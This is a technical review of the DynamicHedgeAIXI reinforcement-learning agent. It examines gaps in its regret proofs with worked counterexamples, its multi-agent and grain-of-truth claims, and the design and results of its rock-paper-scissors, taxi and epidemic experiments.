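Some of the errors are easy to fix. For example, the factor $k$ in Theorem 3 should be $k+1$, because a sequence with $k$ switches has $k+1$ stretches. As printed, the theorem gives a bound of zero for a sequence that never switches, which is wrong whenever the agent's initial models disagree. Mourtada and Maillard's bound for the same kind of sequence uses $k+1$.

Step 5 is weaker than necessary. Using the new model's exact share of the total, $1/|\bar M|$, would halve the constant in Theorem 3.

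Step 4 requires that the reference model does not lose share on average during its stretch. Yang-Zhao and colleagues argue that its loss is, on average, no higher than that of the model with the lowest loss. This argument works for a rival chosen in advance, but the model with the lowest loss depends on the data, and some rival will often be ahead by luck. Jensen's inequality repairs the step. If the reference model generates the rewards, the ratio of the probability a rival gave them to the probability the reference model gave them has an expected value of at most 1. The weighted average of these ratios over all models therefore also has an expected value of at most 1, and by Jensen's inequality its logarithm has an expected value of at most 0.

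The serious gap is in how the proof adds up the one-step divergences. For each time step, it picks the time $l$ whose weights make the divergence largest, but it then uses the same $l$ for every step, although the right $l$ may differ between steps. It also treats the sum as the divergence of one mixture over all the steps. That would be valid if the mixture updated its weights on both the observations and the rewards it predicts, but DynamicHedgeAIXI updates them on rewards alone.

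A simple example shows the consequence. The agent has only one action and receives a reward of 1 whenever a lamp is on. Under model A the lamp is on half the time, and under model B it is always on. Both models predict the reward perfectly given the lamp's state, so both have zero loss and each keeps half the weight forever, even after the lamp has been off many times. Suppose A is correct and is the reference model throughout. The expected reward over ten steps is 5 under A and 10 under B, so the agent's estimate stays at 7.5. The squared error is 6.25 at every step, and the total passes Theorem 2's limit of $2\times10^3\times\ln2\approx1{,}386$ after 222 steps.

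The Φ-BCTW models in the experiments learn how often the lamp is on, so B would soon correct this mistake. But the theorem is supposed to cover any models, and it fails for these two.

Scoring the models on observations as well would fix the lamp example but not the theorem, because each model's value is calculated under its own policy, not the agent's. Suppose resting always gives a reward of 0, and pulling a lever gives −10 according to A and 1 according to B. With equal weights, the agent always rests. Both models correctly predict the reward of 0, so the weights never change. Over ten steps, A's value is 0 and B's is 10, because B's policy pulls the lever every time. The agent's estimate therefore stays at their average, 5, even if A is correct.

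The standard argument does work if the agent scores its models on whole percepts and every model evaluates the policy the agent actually follows. The limit is then $2H^3r_{\max}^2\ln|\bar M|$ per stretch, plus at most the same amount for each arrival, because forecasts made just before an arrival do not include the new model. If every arrival is a switch, the result is again roughly the 136 steps computed above. But meeting these conditions would change the agent considerably, and scoring whole percepts would bring back the "objective mismatch" that Yang-Zhao and colleagues wanted to avoid.

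### What even a corrected theorem would leave open

The theorem assumes that the reference models generate the histories, so each one is the true environment while it is the reference. Taken literally, this means that the world starts to behave like model C when the operator supplies C. A more natural case is a world that stays the same but whose true model is supplied late. The argument for a single stretch takes the earlier history as given, so a corrected bound would apply from the time the true model is supplied. It would not apply if none of the models were true, although Yang-Zhao and colleagues introduce the setting by saying that the models may only approximate the environment.

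A more modest guarantee holds even if none of the models is true. Hedge's regret bound applies to any data, so the agent's total log loss on rewards exceeds that of any admissible sequence by at most $(k+1)\ln|\bar M|$. For 20 switches and 30 models this is about 71, or less than 0.001 per step over 80,000 steps. This seems to me the algorithm's most useful guarantee, but it covers forecasts of the next reward once the new state is known, not the value of a plan.

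Accurate values would not guarantee high rewards either. The theorem allows any policies, so it would also apply to an agent whose models all evaluate a policy of doing nothing. In the example of the two doors, both models correctly assign a value of 10 to their own policies, so the agent's estimate of 10 has no error, yet the agent waits forever and earns nothing. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves a related limitation of exact Bayesian agents, which do not always learn to act optimally.

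### The learning rate when no model is true

In Ng's November 2024 note, *Approximating Solomonoff Induction*, the warning about a learning rate of 1 applies especially to "non-convex" classes of models. A class is non-convex if the average of two of its members can fall outside it.

For example, suppose two models predict a fair coin, one giving heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. The models are equally accurate, and their plain average is exactly right. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100. With $\eta=1$, each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 1.5, and each extra tail does the same for the 0.4 model, so the agent becomes practically certain of a wrong model, favouring it by about $10^{17}$ to 1. With $\eta=0.01$, the odds would be only about 1.5 to 1, and the forecast would be close to 0.5.

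Real failures can be worse than this. Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) applied Bayesian regression to data whose noise varied from point to point, using models that assumed constant noise. As the data grew, the weight shifted to more and more complicated models. Their remedy, SafeBayes, sets the learning rate from the data, and the rate tends to be small in such cases.

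With a lower learning rate $\eta$, DynamicHedgeAIXI's weights would no longer follow Bayes' rule, and its regret bound would grow by a factor of $1/\eta$. The agent would also take longer to recognise a good new model, which the algorithm is mainly designed to do quickly.

### Several agents and the "grain of truth"

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) puts the agent in an environment with other learning agents. Each agent reports how much it values every possible joint action. A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism then picks the joint action with the highest total value and charges each agent for the loss it causes the others. If two agents value a treasure at 100 and 90 and only one can fetch it, the first agent gets it and pays 90.

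Ng and colleagues modify DynamicHedgeAIXI for this purpose. In their version, the models predict payments as well as rewards, and the agent submits its weighted values to the mechanism instead of choosing an action. A guarantee about values would be more useful here than in the original setting, since the mechanism acts on the reported values. Ng and colleagues cite Theorem 2 for this guarantee, so their argument has the same gap.

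Ng and colleagues also argue that a group of such agents may approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. They rely on a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer about repeated games in which each player tracks the others' strategies with a Bayesian mixture and plays a best response to it. Under the theorem, play converges to an approximate equilibrium if the players' beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others really use. Ng and colleagues say that knowledge injection and an expressive logic for writing predicates give this condition "a realistic chance of being realised".

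Injection can help in simple cases. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors repeats rock after winning with it, an operator can add a predicate for that pattern, whereas an agent with a fixed set of features might never find it. The argument for injection is much weaker when the other agents are learning too.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) define the condition precisely in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. A player's beliefs must not rule out any environment that results when the other players choose strategies from a given class, and the player's best response must belong to the same class. Giving every finite history positive probability is not enough, because a fair-coin model does that and still gives probability zero to the infinite sequence that alternates between 0 and 1.

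The second requirement makes the problem circular. A new predicate changes how one agent plays, so the others may need new models of it, which change their play in turn. While injection continues, each agent's environment also depends on what the other agents' operators will add next. An expressive logic ensures that someone could write down a suitable computable model. It does not ensure that this model is among the ten the agent holds, or that the best response is computable. Ng and colleagues point out that AIXI fails the condition for this reason, since it considers only computable environments and other AIXI agents are not computable.

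Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem in theory with reflective oracles, idealised devices that let programs make consistent predictions about programs that use the same device. The resulting strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce ever closer approximations of them but cannot compute how close those approximations are. This approach is very different from adding predicates to a small set of prediction trees.

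The best-response condition is also doubtful. Ng and colleagues cite Theorem 2 in support, but it concerns the accuracy of value estimates under arbitrary policies. As the two-door example shows, averaging the models' separate values does not give a best response to their mixture. Ng and colleagues also rely on *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), in which Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove convergence for agents that use Thompson sampling. Such an agent picks one model at random, with probabilities given by the models' weights, and follows that model's best policy for a while. DynamicHedgeAIXI does not do this. Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one.

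Ng and colleagues offer an alternative for cases where the grain of truth assumption may not hold. By minimising "swap regret", agents can reach a correlated equilibrium, a weaker kind of equilibrium in which their actions may depend on a shared signal. Swap regret is how much better an agent would have done by replacing every use of one action with another. Minimising it requires a different learning algorithm from DynamicHedgeAIXI.

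The pollution-trading example does not test the equilibrium argument, because Ng and colleagues did not run DynamicHedgeAIXI in it. Two oil refineries bid for 15,000 emission permits, sold in five lots. Both bidders are Q-learning agents, which learn the value of each bid directly, without a model of the environment. When Ng and colleagues rewarded them for their joint profit, they learned to collude and drove the permit price to zero.

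## The experiments: rock-paper-scissors, taxi and epidemic control

Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested DynamicHedgeAIXI on three tasks: rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, a taxi on a small grid, and an epidemic in a network of people. A program stood in for the human operator and supplied models that improved on a fixed schedule, so the experiments test how the agent uses good advice but not whether people can provide it.

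### The simulated operator

Each task had two pools of predicates. The informative pool held features that help, or probably help, to describe the task. The uninformative pool held random bits and noisy copies of the informative predicates, which give the original answer only some of the time. To build a model with $d$ predicates, the program drew $\lfloor pd\rfloor$ from the informative pool and the rest from the uninformative pool, where $p$ is the informative share and the brackets mean rounding down.

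The agent held up to ten models. Every 4,000 steps, the program replaced the lowest-weighted one with a new model trained on the steps since the last replacement. The share $p$ started at 0.05 and rose by 0.05 every 4,000 steps. If each rise came just before the replacement, $p$ reached 0.5 at step 36,000 and 1 at step 76,000.

The rounding has an odd effect in rock-paper-scissors, where a model has only two predicates. While $p$ is below 0.5, $2p$ rounds down to zero, so no model that arrives in the first 36,000 steps contains an informative predicate. Models that arrive later contain exactly one until step 76,000, and both from then on. The early models may still have been somewhat useful, since a noisy copy of a good predicate carries some information.

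### The three tasks

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. The informative predicates are "the opponent played rock last round" and "the agent lost last round". When both are true, the agent should play paper. In every other round it should play scissors, because the opponent repeats rock only after beating scissors. An agent that plays this way wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, compared with a third each for random play.

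In the **taxi** task, the agent must pick up a passenger at one corner of a 2×5 grid and drop them off at another. A delivery gives a reward of 100 and hitting a wall gives −1. The agent observes the taxi's position, the passenger's location and the destination, which makes 200 combinations, counting "in the taxi" as a passenger location. Yang-Zhao and colleagues adapted the task from a standard 5×5 version, partly to make the results less sensitive to parameter settings. The informative predicates include the bits of the latest observation and more directly helpful information, such as the bits of the distance to the passenger.

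The **epidemic** task comes from the 2022 paper on Φ-AIXI-CTW. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng took its network of 1,133 people and 5,451 contacts from a dataset of email traffic. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered. At each step, one infectious contact gives an unvaccinated susceptible person a 20% chance of exposure. Also at each step, exposed people have a 30% chance of becoming infectious, infectious people have an 8% chance of recovering, and recovered people have a 10% chance of becoming susceptible again.

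The agent sees only test results. At each step, on average 80% of infectious people take a test, compared with 10% of susceptible or exposed people and 5% of recovered people. The test detects 90% of infections, so about 72% of infectious people test positive at each step, but only 9% of exposed people do. The agent therefore mostly learns about infections after they have begun to spread.

The epidemic problem has eleven actions: do nothing, quarantine at one of five levels, or vaccinate one of five groups. Quarantine and vaccination both use a ranking of people by betweenness centrality, which is how often a person lies on the shortest paths between others. Quarantine cuts all of a person's contacts for one step. At each step, the agent loses one point of reward for each positive test, plus a penalty for its action. In the 2022 version, the penalty was 1 per person quarantined and 0.5 per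 person vaccinated. Ending the epidemic adds 2 per person to the reward, or 2,266 in total. But the agent plans only ten steps ahead and an average infection lasts 12.5 steps, so this bonus affects its plans only when the epidemic is nearly over.

The epidemic predicates describe quantities such as the observed infection rate in part of the network, its change since the last step, and how often the agent has recently chosen a given action. Most predicates return a single bit of such a number. With five bits, for example, the infection rate falls into one of 32 equal ranges. The first bit indicates whether the rate is above one half. The second bit is ambiguous without the first, because it has the same value for rates of 25–50% and 75–100%. A random draw of predicates can easily include one bit without the other.

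| | Rock-paper-scissors | Taxi | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates per model | 2 | 17 | 20 |
| Informative ones at $p$ = 0.05, 0.5 and 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 8, 17 | 1, 10, 20 |
| Planning horizon in steps | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| Search simulations per step | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Random actions at step 40,000, from the listed settings | 1.8% | 1.8% | 96% |

The epidemic problem has eleven actions, so twenty simulations allow fewer than two per action. Φ-AIXI-CTW could work with few simulations because it kept its search tree and value estimates throughout a run. Yang-Zhao and colleagues do not say whether DynamicHedgeAIXI does the same.

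### The baselines

Two of the three baselines, U-Tree and PARSS-DT, grow a decision tree that sorts histories into states. U-Tree splits a state on a predicate if a statistical test shows that the action values differ between the two sides, while PARSS-DT splits it if the values are far enough apart. To keep the comparison fair, Yang-Zhao and colleagues let both methods use all the uninformative predicates but only the informative ones available at the time.

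The third baseline, HedgeAIXI, differs from DynamicHedgeAIXI only in the weight it gives a new model. In HedgeAIXI, a new model inherits the weight of the model it replaces, which is always the lowest in the set. Any difference in the two agents' results should therefore come from this rule.

### Results

Yang-Zhao and colleagues report learning curves averaged over five random seeds. On taxi and epidemic control, both Hedge agents did far better than U-Tree and PARSS-DT. The Hedge agents' curves were flat at first, when the models contained little but noise, and rose as better models arrived. The paper's best evidence for its main idea is that DynamicHedgeAIXI began to improve sooner than HedgeAIXI, most clearly on taxi. This is probably because HedgeAIXI's good models first had to make up for the losses of the bad models they replaced, as the earlier calculation of inherited weights would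 predict.

The poor results of the two tree methods are weaker evidence. Both failed on taxi and epidemic control in 2022, when Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng gave them every candidate predicate from the start, so the gradual arrival of features can't be the main cause of their failure. Yang-Zhao and colleagues suggest that these tasks require many predicates at once, while the trees test them one at a time. In the taxi task, for example, "the taxi is in the left column" is useful only to an agent that knows which column it is heading for. On its own, the predicate may not affect the values, in which case the tree never splits on it.

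In rock-paper-scissors, U-Tree was more stable than both Hedge agents. It quickly found the two predicates it needed and made no further splits. DynamicHedgeAIXI was unstable early on but eventually played optimally. Yang-Zhao and colleagues attribute this instability to weight repeatedly moving to new models. That is probably not the whole explanation, because HedgeAIXI was unstable too and gives its new models the lowest weight in the set.

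The injection schedule may also be to blame. Between steps 36,000 and 76,000, each new model had one of the two informative predicates and never both. The agent cannot take a predicate from one model and combine it with a predicate from another, since it only averages what the models predict. If the agent plays at random, the opponent plays rock after 56% of the rounds in which it played rock, and after 62% of the rounds that the agent lost. Only a model with both predicates can tell when rock is certain. U-Tree can put both in the same tree. (There is a way around the problem: an agent that loses only when it plays scissors knows that every loss was to rock, so "the agent lost last round" is then enough.)

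For epidemic control, Yang-Zhao and colleagues also plotted the weights of the models in a single run from step 40,000 to step 60,000. The leading model's weight fell sharply whenever a new model entered, and most of the weight soon moved to the best predictor. Two of the new models took the lead, out of four to six depending on how the endpoints are counted. So the agent did not always give the newest model the most weight, even though the number of informative predicates in each new model was rising from about 11 to about 16 out of 20. Since a new model enters with at most a tenth of the weight, any larger fall in the leader's weight must have come from the new model's first predictions.

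### What the experiments did not test

One possible criticism of the paper by Yang-Zhao and colleagues is its choice of comparisons, although an enthusiastic reviewer quoted in Ng's announcement of the paper was "not sure whether any critique can be reasonably offered".

The experiments omit Φ-AIXI-CTW, although Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng had run it on the same three tasks against the same two tree methods. Including it would have shown how much performance an agent loses when its features arrive gradually instead of all at the start. The experiments also omit neural reinforcement learning and any other standard method that works directly on observations. The taxi task has only 200 possible observations, so a learner could store a separate value for every observation and action. Success on it is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would compare with ordinary methods.

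The experiments also lack a comparison with a simpler rule that always follows the newest model. This rule might do well here because the informative share never falls, and it would need no weights. It would do badly if the operator's later ideas were worse than the earlier ones. DynamicHedge ought to be most useful in that situation, but the experiments never create it.

The experiments also don't include false advice. The bad predicates are only noisy, and every model learns its probabilities from the agent's own experience. A bad predicate can therefore waste data and take up one of the ten places, but it can't add a false claim about the environment. An operator who supplied a finished model, with its probabilities already set, could do much more harm.

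The simulation is in one way harder than real use would be. A person could watch the agent, notice a specific mistake and write a predicate to correct it, while the program drew predicates without regard to what the agent was doing. The wasted third vaccinations in the 2022 paper would have been an obvious mistake to test this on. But the appendix by Yang-Zhao and colleagues lists the same six families of epidemic predicates as that paper, and none of them records who has already had two doses.

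All the experiments kept the learning rate at 1, so they also don't show whether the decreasing rate recommended in *Approximating Solomonoff Induction* would help in practice.

### Random actions

The probability of a random action, $\epsilon$, is multiplied by a constant factor at every step. In rock-paper-scissors and taxi, $\epsilon$ starts at 0.999 and the factor is 0.9999. It therefore falls to 37% after 10,000 steps and to 2.7% by step 36,000, when the first informative predicates are added in rock-paper-scissors. A model added then is trained almost entirely on actions chosen using the older models, and may have little data on the alternatives. Ng and colleagues later suggested that the individual models could use "knowledge-seeking" policies, which favour informative actions. They did not test this, but it might help models that are added late.

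The epidemic settings, by contrast, reduce exploration too slowly. With the listed starting value of 0.9999 and decay factor of 0.999999, about 90% of actions would still be random after 100,000 steps. During the period for which Yang-Zhao and colleagues plotted the weights, the agent would have chosen its own action only 4–6% of the time. Random actions would take about 3.5 million steps to fall to 3%, the level at which the 2022 agent stopped reducing its exploration.

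This is hard to reconcile with a learning curve that clearly rises as better models arrive, since the agent's own choices would barely affect its average reward. The factor may be a misprint. With 0.99999, random actions would fall to 37% after 100,000 steps. Alternatively, the runs may have been much longer than the weight plot suggests, or the curves may come from separate test runs without random actions. If the printed value is right and the curves include the random actions, the epidemic results are weak evidence of how well the agent chooses actions. This would affect the weight plot less, because it concerns how well rewards are predicted. For now, the taxi results are better evidence that injected models improve the agent's behavior.

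### The burden on the expert

Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their approach places a "huge burden" of learning on the human expert. By step 76,000 in the epidemic task, the program simulating the expert had supplied 19 new models with a total of 209 informative predicates, counting repeats. A human operator would have to think of such features, express them in a formal language and judge which ones might help. Someone who understood the task that well might prefer to write the whole model, or the policy, by hand.

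As a remedy, the paper proposes generating predicates semi-automatically. RF-BDD, the feature selector from 2022, could run on small batches of recent experience and pass the predicates it selects to the agent. DynamicHedge suits this approach because it would give little weight to models built on predicates that RF-BDD selected by luck.

Small batches could be a problem for RF-BDD. With subsets of eight predicates, as in 2022, and eleven actions, it has to estimate reward odds for 2,816 combinations of state and action. A batch of 4,000 steps would provide an average of 1.4 examples of each. Some combinations would be much more common than others, but many estimates would be based on one or two observations. Larger batches or smaller subsets would help, but larger batches would slow updates and smaller subsets would miss features that matter only together.

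RF-BDD also selects only from existing candidates, so it could not have supplied the missing vaccination predicate. Yang-Zhao and colleagues name a second option for future work, statistical predicate invention, in which a program constructs new predicates from data. This would come closer to replacing the expert, but the program would have to search a far larger space.

Ng and colleagues returned to the idea in their work on social cost. They describe two main uses of the setting, one with a human operator and one with an external process that regularly constructs features and injects them into the agent. They report no experiment with the external process.
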